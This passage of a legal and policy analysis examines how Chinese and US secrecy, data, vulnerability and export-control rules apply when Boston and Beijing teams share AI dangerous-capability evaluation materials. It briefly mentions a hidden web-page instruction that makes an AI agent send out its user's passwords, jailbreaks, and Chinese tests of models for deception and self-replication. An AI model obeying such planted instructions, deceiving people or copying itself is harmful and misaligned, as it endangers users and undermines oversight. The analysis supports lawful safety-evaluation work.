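The science ministry and the secrecy administration (2015) set more detailed rules for science. Officials must classify a scientific matter if a leak could weaken defence or public security, reduce China's competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or damage the country's reputation and foreign relations.

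The competitiveness ground is much broader than any ground concerning weapons. It could cover a detailed analysis of why the best Chinese model fails at certain tasks, which might help a foreign rival more than it would help an attacker. However, the 2015 rules leave the precise scope to a separate list. They also exclude matters already public in China or abroad, and those with neither international competitive value nor a connection to defence or public security.

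The rules also cover private work. An individual whose results meet the test should have them evaluated and, once they prove mature and reliable, submit them to the provincial science authority for classification. US officials, by contrast, generally can't classify work that the government neither owns nor controls. A Chinese researcher without a state contract may therefore have a duty to submit a finding that an American researcher could simply publish.

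There is no general requirement in these rules for every Chinese scientist to clear every paper. The duty falls on three groups:

1. State bodies and organisations that handle state secrets must check each item before they release it. The implementing regulations put this as reviewing first and publishing afterwards.
2. Staff with access to secrets must go through a review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange.
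3. An organisation running a classified project must review its papers and foreign exchanges in advance.

Universities can add their own approval steps. Northwest A&F University's secrecy rules make a committee responsible for secrecy approval of outside exchanges and publicity. They also recognise "internal matters", which aren't state secrets but aren't suitable for release. Other universities' rules may differ. If a professor in Shanghai says that a harmless draft needs another signature, the requirement may come from the university rather than from national rules, and the Boston team should ask which.

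The 2015 rules are meant to keep secrecy from harming scientists' careers. Institutions must not penalize scientists in award and promotion decisions because their secret work is unpublished, and must judge papers on their merits even when secrecy prevents publication.

### Approval before a foreigner sees a secret

Under the 2010 version of the law, a state body needed a confidentiality agreement and approval from a central or provincial department before it could give secrets to foreigners. The 2024 version refers to "state regulations" instead. The implementing regulations still require a review, an agreement and supervision of how the foreign party keeps the secret, so the change is not a relaxation.

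For scientific secrets, the 2015 rules set out who approves:

- Top secret material should not go abroad at all. If an exception is necessary, the responsible central department must agree and the science ministry must approve.
- Secret material needs approval from the responsible central department.
- Confidential material needs approval from that department or its provincial counterpart.

Open research visits, open joint projects and private correspondence must not involve scientific secrets, so the Shanghai and Boston teams cannot include them in an ordinary exchange of drafts. If the Shanghai team did obtain approval to share them, the confidentiality agreement could cause the Boston team to lose its fundamental-research exclusion for whatever the agreement covers.

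### Tests of models that the state uses

The state secrets law probably doesn't affect most commercial evaluations, because exposure depends more on who the customer is than on what is tested. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* finds that the 2024 changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, though it advises multinationals that deal with them to take care.

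Suppose the Shanghai laboratory runs the same network test for four customers. The last column is an estimate, since the secrecy lists aren't public.

| Customer and model | Likely status of the unpublished results |
|---|---|
| A company, testing its shopping assistant | Neither kind of secret; contract and trade-secret law apply |
| A city government, testing a chatbot that answers residents' questions | Possibly a work secret, above all the unfixed weaknesses |
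| A ministry, testing a model inside a classified document system | Very likely a state secret |
| The army, testing a model that selects targets | Very likely a state secret under military rules |

In the third case, even a short summary is risky. The implementing regulations require a body to classify new material at the same level as an existing secret if the material summarises, compiles or fills in the details of that secret. If the design of the document system is secret, a report on how the model broke into it may have to be classified at the same level. The forty simulated networks could be too, if the laboratory copied them from the real one.

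The 2025 rules also cover records that are harmless individually but reach a certain precision or scale together. The body holding them must protect them and ask for a decision if they meet the general test for a state secret. For example, someone might be able to map a whole government system from 800 transcripts, even though one failed login to its server reveals little.

The law also normally requires staff who do classified work for a company to be Chinese nationals, so the German engineer in Shanghai couldn't join the third or fourth project.

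Work secrets are new to the law itself. Article 64 covers matters that state bodies, and other organisations under the law, produce or obtain in their duties and that are not state secrets but would do some harm if leaked. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* points out that the term has no clear definition. Central bodies are supposed to write lists of work secrets for their own sectors, and officials responsible for a serious leak can face disciplinary action.

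Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the changes add little risk for companies, because the rules on work secrets mainly bind government staff. That seems right about punishment, but it is less reassuring for a laboratory that tests a city government's chatbot. The city can extend the duty of secrecy to the laboratory by contract, and a foreign co-author may be unable to check what the duty covers, because the city may not have published its list of work secrets.

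### Important data and core data

The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). It covers any record of information, whether or not it is classified as secret.

Core data, in the wording quoted by the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2021), is data related to "national security, lifelines of the national economy", important matters of people's livelihood and major public interests. Important data is a wider class, which regulations in force since January 2025 describe as data in particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision or scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused.

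Regulators in each sector draw up the catalogues of important data, as Han Kun explains, so there is no single list. In June 2026, for example, the transport ministry issued data-security rules for its sector. A national standard, *Guidelines for security classification and grading of scientific data* (2025), helps institutes grade research data, but it is recommended rather than binding.

Anyone sending important data abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The sender assesses the risks itself and applies through the CAC's provincial office. The CAC normally has 45 working days to decide after accepting the application, and approval lasts three years. The law prescribes stricter management for core data but describes no separate route for exporting it, so a laboratory should assume that core data can't be exported.

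In March 2024 the CAC eased these rules considerably. A sender has to apply for an assessment of important data only if a regulator has told it that its data is important or has published a notice saying so. Data from academic cooperation can leave China without an assessment if it contains neither personal information nor important data. For most senders, exporting personal information requires an assessment only if it covers more than one million people in a calendar year, or more than 10,000 if the information is sensitive, such as health or financial records. For between 100,000 and one million people, or for smaller amounts of sensitive information, the sender normally needs a standard contract or a certification instead.

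The effect on an evaluation depends on where its contents came from:

- **Test questions.** Forty invented networks contain no one's records and can probably leave freely under data law. A copy of a power company's real network is a different matter, and the laboratory should ask the energy regulator before it sends one.
- **User logs.** Suppose the laboratory samples real conversations with a medical chatbot to see how often it gives dangerous advice. If the sample names 12,000 patients, the laboratory needs an assessment. If it names 300, the contract or certification is normally enough.
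- **Transcripts.** These take on the status of whatever the model touched. An agent that searched a hospital's live records during a test has copied patients' data into its transcript, even if the test was about scheduling.

Properly anonymising personal information helps more under Chinese privacy law than under the American rule on bulk data, because the Chinese law doesn't apply to anonymised information. Anonymisation doesn't help with important data, which doesn't have to be about people.

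### Requests from courts and police

Article 36 poses a risk to joint projects. In China Justice Observer's translation, it bars organisations and individuals in China from providing data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without approval from the Chinese authorities. It makes no exception for harmless data. Han Kun points out that the final draft raised the penalties significantly, and an organisation now faces fines of up to five million yuan in serious cases.

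If BIS investigates the Boston laboratory and demands the transcripts, the laboratory can hand over its own copies, but its Shanghai partner needs approval to supply files stored in Shanghai for that purpose. Sending those files to Boston first, knowing that they will go to BIS, would look like an attempt to evade the rule. It is less clear whether the partner needs approval to supply files for a licence application, because BIS then acts as a licensing office and not obviously as an enforcement body.

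The two laboratories can avoid much of this by deciding at the start which records each will need as proof that it complied with its own country's law and, where the law allows, keeping copies in both countries.

Chinese authorities can obtain the same files more easily. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2021) requires police and security organs that need data for national security or criminal investigations to complete "strict approval formalities", and it requires the organisations concerned to cooperate. A Boston laboratory that keeps its private test questions on a Shanghai server should plan for the possibility that Chinese authorities will request them.

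### Unpatched flaws in software

Three Chinese agencies issued the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. "Network products" include hardware and software.

According to a summary by the law firm Han Kun, the best-known duty falls on the product's provider, which must check a reported flaw, arrange a repair, and file the flaw with the industry ministry's platform within two days. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, also lists this among suppliers' duties. Both firms are right about the text of the rules, which only encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* wrongly reported that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

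The ministry may apply the rules more strictly than they are written. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in its logging tool Log4j. Chinese media then reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well. Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, but it may have had extra duties as a partner of the ministry's reporting platform, so the case doesn't prove that every researcher must report flaws to the ministry.

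A filing includes the product's name, model and version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, according to SESEC, a European standards project in China. The platform passes the information to two other national security bodies. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso argued in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that flaws also reach the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign intelligence. If they're right, an American evaluator who responsibly reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer may be informing the ministry within days, but the manufacturer can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

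For joint testing, the more important provision is the ban on giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. In the router case, the Shanghai laboratory may tell:

- the router's manufacturer, even if it's American
- the Chinese industry ministry
- everyone, usually once the manufacturer has a fix, if it publishes the flaw according to the rules

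In the meantime, it may not tell its co-author in Boston. It also may not tell a foreign coordination centre that specialises in getting flaws fixed, because the centre doesn't provide the product. The Chinese exception is therefore narrower than the American exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, which does cover coordinators.

The ban arguably doesn't cover private emails, because it appears in an article about people who release vulnerability information to the public through platforms, media, conferences and competitions. But the item itself refers to *providing* undisclosed information to foreigners, and a laboratory that relied on the less strict reading would be taking a large risk to share one file. It would do better to search the 800 transcripts for real flaws and remove them before sending the rest.

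The rules also forbid tools written specifically to exploit flaws. ITPro quotes them as banning the collection, sale or publication of vulnerability information, but the fuller quotation in The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021) includes the word "illegally". Without that word, the ban would rule out ordinary security research.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The 2021 vulnerability rules were not written with language models in mind. Whether a weakness in a model counts as a vulnerability under them probably depends on what it lets an attacker do.

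A bug in the program that serves the model is an ordinary software flaw. A hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent send out its user's passwords is very close to one, since it gives an outsider control over a networked product. A prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin is harder to classify as a software flaw, because it defeats a safeguard without making the network or the user's data less secure.

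Chinese officials already use the word "vulnerability" broadly. State media reported in September 2025 that the country's first public crowd-testing of large models had found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models. This doesn't settle what the 2021 rules cover, because the organizers of an event can call its findings whatever they like. But it suggests that a regulator would find it natural to treat a serious model weakness as a vulnerability, and a cautious laboratory should assume that a regulator would do so.

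On that assumption, a researcher in Shanghai who finds a jailbreak in a Claude model may report it to Anthropic, because Anthropic provides the product, but must not send it to Britain's AI Security Institute before it is public. If the model is Chinese, its developer has two days to report the jailbreak to the ministry.

### Counter-espionage law

Sharing a document can be legally risky in China even if no one has classified it. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in effect since July 2023, covers stealing, buying or illegally providing "other documents, data, materials or items" related to national security and interests, as well as the state secrets and intelligence covered by the previous version.

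The activity must involve a foreign party, and providing the material must be illegal. Every exchange with Boston meets the first condition. The second is circular, which weakens the protection it should give open science. To know whether sending a file is espionage, the sender must know whether another rule forbids it, and the secrecy lists aren't public. "Intelligence" is vague too. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined it for criminal cases as matters that concern national security and interests and that either are not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules.

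Not every unpublished evaluation is at risk. A shopping assistant's score, for example, has no serious connection to national security. But a researcher who finds that a widely used Chinese model can disable power-grid software should get written clearance before showing the unpublished finding to a foreigner, because it plainly has such a connection.

### Travel limits and reported plans

Chinese law requires staff with access to state secrets to get approval before leaving the country. The implementing regulations also require secrecy training before the trip and prompt reports on relevant events abroad. The restrictions continue for a set period after staff leave the job. The Counter-Espionage Law also lets the state security authorities bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if the trip might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests.

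The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Neither report cited a published rule for AI researchers, so workshop organisers can't predict who will be able to attend. Researchers may find it easier to accept an invitation to Singapore than one to Boston.

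Chinese officials could also make it an offence under the 2015 National Security Law to steal or leak proprietary model technology, according to a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 summarised by RANE, a risk-analysis firm. The report describes only a discussion, and the officials had not settled the scope. It also said that officials had met AI companies to discuss export limits on advanced models, which Announcement No. 48 later proposed.

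Existing law already covers part of the gap it would fill. Since 2021, China's Criminal Law has punished anyone who steals trade secrets for a foreign party or illegally gives them to one, with more than five years in prison in serious cases. A tester who gives a foreign party a developer's unpublished architecture could already be prosecuted under this provision.

### What Chinese evaluators publish

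For all these rules, Chinese institutions do publish dangerous-capability findings, including findings about Chinese models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. The lab tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but the lab couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. The report includes the methods, scores and selected examples, but not the complete record of every run. An update in February 2026 covered five areas and left out biology and chemistry, though attributing the omission to secrecy law would be speculation.

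Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, launched a public monitoring platform in late 2025. It scores about 50 models from Chinese, American and European developers on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The platform relies largely on existing public benchmarks, so a foreign team can repeat much of the work without receiving anything from China.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, has published summary results from its AI Safety Benchmark since 2024. The summaries show how groups of models performed but don't include the full bank of test questions. Many American evaluators also keep their questions private.

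A Chinese institute with close ties to the state can publish a method and a score, even on cyberattacks. That is useful evidence about tests of commercial models, but very weak evidence about models that ministries or the army use, because results that officials had classified wouldn't be public.

Developers are less open. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks. The company hadn't published the results, and the report gave no legal reason for that.

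## Working through one exchange in both directions

A university group in Boston and a research institute in Beijing want to compare how they test AI models for dangerous abilities. BIS has put the institute on the Entity List for all items subject to the EAR. One member of the Boston group is a Chinese doctoral student on a student visa. The group takes no government money and has signed no confidentiality agreements. Both teams have tested only commercial chatbots, and neither works for a ministry or an army.

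Each team offers the other its own version of six items:

1. a twelve-page written method for a cyber test
2. the unpublished software that runs the test
3. 500 held-out biology questions with answer keys, 40 of them flagged as sensitive
4. a table of scores for eight models
5. transcripts of 60 conversations in which a model's safeguards failed
6. a report on one unpatched flaw in a commercial router

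### From Boston to Beijing

The scores are the easiest item to share. A bare percentage probably isn't technology, so the group can email the table even to a listed institute. It should send only the numbers, because the same reasoning wouldn't cover a column of notes on why each model failed.

If the group plans to publish the method, it could lawfully send the draft to a co-author at the institute now. But posting the method publicly first takes a day and avoids any dispute over whether sharing it was lawful.

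The software is a harder case because the group hasn't decided whether to release it publicly. Until the group releases it, the program is probably EAR99, so the group could send it to most Chinese universities without a licence. It would need a licence to send it to this institute, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. If the group puts the program in an open repository, the institute can download it like anyone else.

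The biology file needs to be split. Most of the 460 ordinary questions read like an examination paper and are probably not technology, but the group shouldn't rely on that, because even one answer key that did count as technology would need a licence for this recipient. The keys to the 40 flagged questions contain a virologist's unpublished laboratory steps for listed pathogens. These keys are likely to be controlled technology for any foreign destination, and the group shouldn't send them.

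Leaving out the 40 flagged questions reduces precision only slightly. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, the standard error rises from 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions to 2.3 with 460. The greater loss is in coverage, because the flagged questions are probably the most informative about danger.

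Suppose 45 of the 60 transcripts show the chatbot being abusive or repeating textbook hazards, and 15 contain working attack code. The group has decided not to publish any of them. The 15 probably contain controlled technology, and any of the 45 that count as technology also need a licence because of who the recipient is. The group could instead publish a redacted version that gives the type of request, the number of attempts and the seriousness of the answer.

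The flaw report should go to the router's manufacturer. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure doesn't cover sending it to the institute.

### What the doctoral student may see

The test for an ordinary release to a Chinese citizen applies to the student, because she isn't the institute. She can work with the method, the software, the scores, the 460 questions and the 45 milder transcripts. The group needs a licence before it shows her the 40 flagged keys or the 15 transcripts with attack code.

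The status of the flaw report is unsettled. A description of where the bug lies may be harmless, but a working exploit probably contains controlled technology, and the group has promised the manufacturer not to disclose the flaw yet. If she found the flaw herself, telling her about it can hardly count as a release, but showing her a colleague's exploit still could.

All of this assumes she isn't acting for the institute. If it pays her, or expects her to report back, the group has to treat the institute as the recipient.

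### The return flow

The institute's method and scores concern a commercial chatbot. They match no entry in the catalogue and are unlikely to be secret, so the institute can send them to Boston after any review it requires.

The institute seems free to send its software abroad if it is a general test program. If the program also searches real software for flaws, the institute probably has to register under Announcement No. 48 before it lets the Boston side run it. The institute should leave out any module that rewrites malicious code.

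The 460 ordinary questions contain no personal records or restricted technology. The institute has to check the 40 flagged questions against the dual-use list and the new biomedical entries, and may need a licence or a registration for them.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under Chinese law is unsettled, and so is the status of the transcripts. The safer course is to report the failures to the chatbot's developer and send the Boston group only a summary. The report on the router flaw can't go to the Boston group until it is lawfully public, unless that group makes the router.

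If the Boston group fixes a bug in the institute's private software and emails the corrected file back, it has exported an item to a listed party. The institute could avoid the problem by publishing its software before sharing it, and the Boston group could then post the correction publicly.

In the table, "do not send" means either that a rule forbids the transfer, or that the sender would need a licence it can't realistically expect to get and publication would be irresponsible.

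| Item | Student in Boston | Boston to Beijing | Beijing to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written method | Free | Free once published | Free |
| Test software | Free | Free once published | Free if general; registration needed if it finds flaws in real software |
| 460 ordinary questions | Free | Unsettled while private; free once published | Free |
| 40 flagged questions | Licence needed | Do not send | Licence or registration may be needed |
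| Scores | Free | Free | Free |
| Safeguard-failure transcripts | Free for 45; licence needed for 15 | Do not send; redacted version free once published | Unsettled |
| Unpatched flaw | Unsettled | Do not send before publication | Do not send before publication |

If the two teams sign a technology contract, the Chinese side also has to register it.

### Choices that change an answer

Publishing the material before sharing it changes the most answers. It takes a day or two once the co-authors agree, and it would make nearly everything that Boston holds legal to share. It would also end all secrecy, since attackers and developers can read a public file as easily as the institute can. Publishing the 460 questions would end their use as a held-out test. The group could instead retire 100 of them and keep 360, which would raise the standard error to about 2.6 points.

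For software, an open repository serves the same purpose but needs more preparation, probably a week or two. The group has to remove passwords, held-out tasks and the solutions to the test networks from both the current files and the repository's history, where deleted files normally remain readable. On the Chinese side, an open release may itself need registration if the annex to the October announcement lists the software.

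The teams could also agree on a public method and each write their own questions. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic approach, and the phrase describes this plan well. Neither side gives up any questions, so the arrangement reveals almost nothing secret, but it takes months of work because both sides have to write and check a full set.

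The results are also harder to compare. Suppose both teams test the same open-weight model, and it scores 62% on Boston's questions and 55% on Beijing's. With 100 questions on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 460 on each side, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points, and the gap is probably real. But the gap may exist only because Beijing wrote harder questions. If both teams run several models, they can at least see whether the models rank in the same order on both sets.

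Working through a standards body could let the group share private EAR99 material with the institute, provided the exchange really serves a standard the participants mean to publish. This might cover the software and some of the milder transcripts, but it wouldn't cover the attack code or the flagged keys. The loss of secrecy is moderate, because other participants see the drafts. The process is also slow. A formal international standard typically takes about three years, though two laboratories writing a shared protocol could finish much sooner.

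Asking for an official answer reveals less to the public but more to governments, since several US departments may read a licence application. BIS's rules give it 14 days to classify an item, 30 to give an advisory opinion and 90 to resolve a licence application or refer it upwards, though time spent waiting for information may not count. Learning that the software is EAR99 could settle the matter for an unlisted university, but it settles very little for this institute, which is listed.

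A Chinese sender may face several reviews. If one item needed the first stage of a catalogue licence, a data-export assessment and a decision on its secrecy level, and the authorities handled them one after another, the normal review periods would total about 95 working days, or 19 weeks. A team with a paper deadline should probably drop that item.

### Which material is safer to offer

A lawful transfer can still help a rival build a more dangerous system. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined this risk for four areas of safety research: methods for verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, infrastructure, and evaluations. For each area they asked whether cooperation could:

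- advance the most capable AI systems worldwide
- help a rival to catch up
- expose other sensitive information
- give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software

They judged verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though they didn't advise against the other two.

Their reasons matter more for the six items than their ranking does. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, so the method is good to offer. But evaluators also use elicitation techniques to get a model's best performance, and these can improve the model directly. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a prompt and is now built into the instructions of some reasoning models. If the Boston method has a section on elicitation, that section needs the most thought.

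High-level test software, such as the British government's Inspect, probably doesn't expose sensitive national information. Joint testing is riskier than a jointly written question set because a partner may need privileged access to the models and the systems that run the tests. The paper also mentions early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private. These might one day let the institute run Boston's questions without reading them, but the questions would still have to stay out of China to avoid an export.

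The paper rests on its authors' judgement, supported by examples, and has no experimental or scoring data. It doesn't weigh the benefits of cooperation, and the authors say their list of risks is incomplete. It also isn't a legal analysis, and many cyber evaluations it would class as sensitive can be published lawfully in the United States.

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined what the two countries already agree on. They collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They tagged 430 passages by topic and graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

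The two sides overlapped strongly on the need for reliable systems and transparency towards users. They overlapped moderately on model evaluations, adversarial testing and dangerous capabilities, and weakly on privacy and the disclosure of information. Both wanted standardised tests, but they tested for different things. One Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under content security, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas American documents focused on how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon. A Boston group that offers biology questions may therefore find that its partner has been measuring whether a model produces prohibited content.

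Siddiqui and colleagues suggest leaving tests related to national security to governments and using standards talks for commercial product safety. For the two teams, that would mean starting with questions about reliability or false answers and leaving biology for later.

The findings are dated. Much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded, and Chinese institutes have published more tests of dangerous capabilities since 2024. Two authors graded each case of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the team didn't formally measure how consistently its members had tagged the passages. Two governments can also both care about cyber tests because each fears the other's hackers, so agreement on paper doesn't show that a topic is safe to discuss.

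RAND's 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* is more cautious. It argues that many safety techniques also help developers build more capable systems. For instance, an evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks could help someone train that skill. Safer systems might also tempt China to use AI in more military roles. The commentary recommends favouring non-technical topics, such as risk-management procedures and incident reporting, over technical ones.

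RAND accepts part of the obvious reply, that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress becomes much faster. It also sees value in talking early. During the Cold War, earlier contact between experts made it easier for the United States to share with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials withheld the same technology from Pakistan, partly because they feared that having it would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

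The commentary argues from examples and doesn't estimate how often a shared evaluation has sped up anyone's development. Its premise that America clearly leads in technical safety dates from January 2025. Still, its point about cyber tests is sound, and it conflicts with the legal advice. The rules favor publication, but published attack exercises are available to every developer in the world, including the institute. A group worried about RAND's argument should publish only the method and withhold the exercises from everyone.

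Together, the three sources support offering the scores and the method first, without the elicitation section, and then the general parts of the software. The transcripts and the flagged questions come last because of both the risk and the law.

### The official route

Since September 2026 the two governments have had their own channel to build on. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

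Within a week the presidents had agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House, which calls the technology SI, said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese State Council said "in" November.

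Evaluation is on the agenda, at least for Washington. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. That phrase describes the Boston group's method fairly well, but it doesn't obviously include transcripts or held-out questions.

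Few details of the incident channel are public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that no public statement said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, listed what the talks still had to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report and how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

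It isn't clear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. Five days later, a photo caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the dialogue as due that month.

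A government exchange has legal protections that a private one lacks. In the United States, officials with the right authority can declassify the government's own information or approve its release to a foreign government. Section 740.11 of the EAR also provides a licence exception for exports that a US agency makes to carry out an authorised programme with a foreign government. In China, the competent department can approve the transfer of a secret that an institute could not send on its own. If a ministry receives the material, the sender isn't dealing directly with a listed institute.

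The Boston group could use this route for the most sensitive items. Giving the flaw report or the transcripts to a US agency isn't an export. The agency could then decide whether to warn its Chinese counterpart, but the group would lose control over the timing and wording of the warning.

This cover doesn't extend to private participants. Neither of the quoted September statements exempts laboratories from export rules, so a professor who attends an official dialogue still needs a licence to hand over a controlled file. The section 740.11 exception is unlikely to help if the ministry forwards the file to the institute, because BIS allows almost no exceptions for listed parties.

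A programme run by a US state would have the same limit. 玉渊谭天 quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney as suggesting that California could move first while federal cooperation is slow. California could host a meeting and help build trust, but it can't license exports.

### Common errors and the traces they leave

Most mistakes in an exchange like this are small, and many leave a visible trace before anything goes wrong:

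- Treating a planned paper as cover for the whole project folder. The release plan names the paper, but the outgoing archive also contains logs that the plan never mentions.
- Calling a repository open when it isn't. Its settings show a list of approved users, or its terms forbid people to pass the files on.
- Explaining more than the paper says. The method is public, but a long email adds unpublished details about which prompts worked.
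- Checking the address and not the project. The professor writes from an unlisted university, while the meeting agenda or the funding line names the listed institute.
- Sending the answer keys along with the questions. The spreadsheet has a hidden column, or a second sheet that nobody opened.
- Missing a real flaw in a transcript. The file names a product and version for which the manufacturer has published no security notice.
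- Giving a student access by default. The shared drive lets every group member open the folder of flagged questions.
- Relying on encryption. BIS doesn't treat some transfers of end-to-end encrypted files as exports, but that rule doesn't apply if the sender intentionally stores them in China.
- Clearing only one side. The folder holds a careful American memo and no Chinese registration receipt, although the file came from Beijing.

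If the group discovers that it has sent something unlawfully, it should stop work on that item and call the university's export office. Helping the institute to install or repair the file could be a second violation, because the EAR forbid people to service an item they know was exported illegally. BIS gives credit for voluntary disclosure when it sets a penalty.

### Records to keep

For each transfer, the Boston group should keep the exact version of the file, the date, the recipient's name and employer, and a dated copy of the Entity List check. It should also record the classification, who made it and why. For published material, the group should keep the public address and the time of posting, preferably with an archived copy, because the order of events may decide the case. It should also record the date of any decision to withhold a result.

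The institute should keep its internal approval, any registration receipt or licence, and a note of how it checked the material for secrets, protected data and undisclosed flaws. Each side should store its own evidence, because China limits the supply of files to foreign investigators.

The EAR require people to keep export records for five years, counted from the latest of several events, such as the export itself or a known re-export. The US rule on bulk sensitive data requires records of the transactions it covers to be kept for ten years. A project subject to both rules could keep all its records for ten years.

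### Maximum penalties

The table gives the maximum penalties under the main statutes and regulations. The US civil amounts are those the agencies set in their January 2025 inflation adjustments.

| Law | Criminal maximum | Civil or administrative maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EAR (50 U.S.C. 4819) | $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of export privileges |
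| ITAR (22 U.S.C. 2778) | $1 million per violation and 20 years | $1,271,078 or twice the value, whichever is greater |
| US bulk-data rule (50 U.S.C. 1705) | $1 million and 20 years | $377,700 or twice the value, whichever is greater |
| China's Export Control Law, unlicensed export | Prosecution under the Criminal Law | Ten times the illegal turnover, or 5 million yuan if turnover is under 500,000 yuan |
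| China's technology export regulations | Prosecution under the Criminal Law | Five times the illegal proceeds |
| China's Data Security Law, unlawful export of important data | Prosecution under the Criminal Law | 10 million yuan |
| China's Criminal Law, giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners (Articles 111 and 113) | Life in prison, or death in the gravest cases | Not applicable |

US prosecutors have to prove that a person broke the EAR willfully, but BIS can impose a civil penalty for an honest mistake. If the Boston group sent the institute the software, the flagged questions and the transcripts in three emails, BIS could treat each email as a violation. The files have no price, so the fixed maximum of $374,474 per violation would apply, for a total of about $1.12 million. Losing its export privileges could be worse for a university, because that could disrupt projects unrelated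 to AI.

The Chinese fines for technology exports depend on payment, so researchers who exchange information for free may face a small fine or none under those regulations. The danger for the institute's staff is in the last row of the table. If officials decide that an unpublished flaw or test result was a state secret or intelligence, the lack of payment makes no difference.
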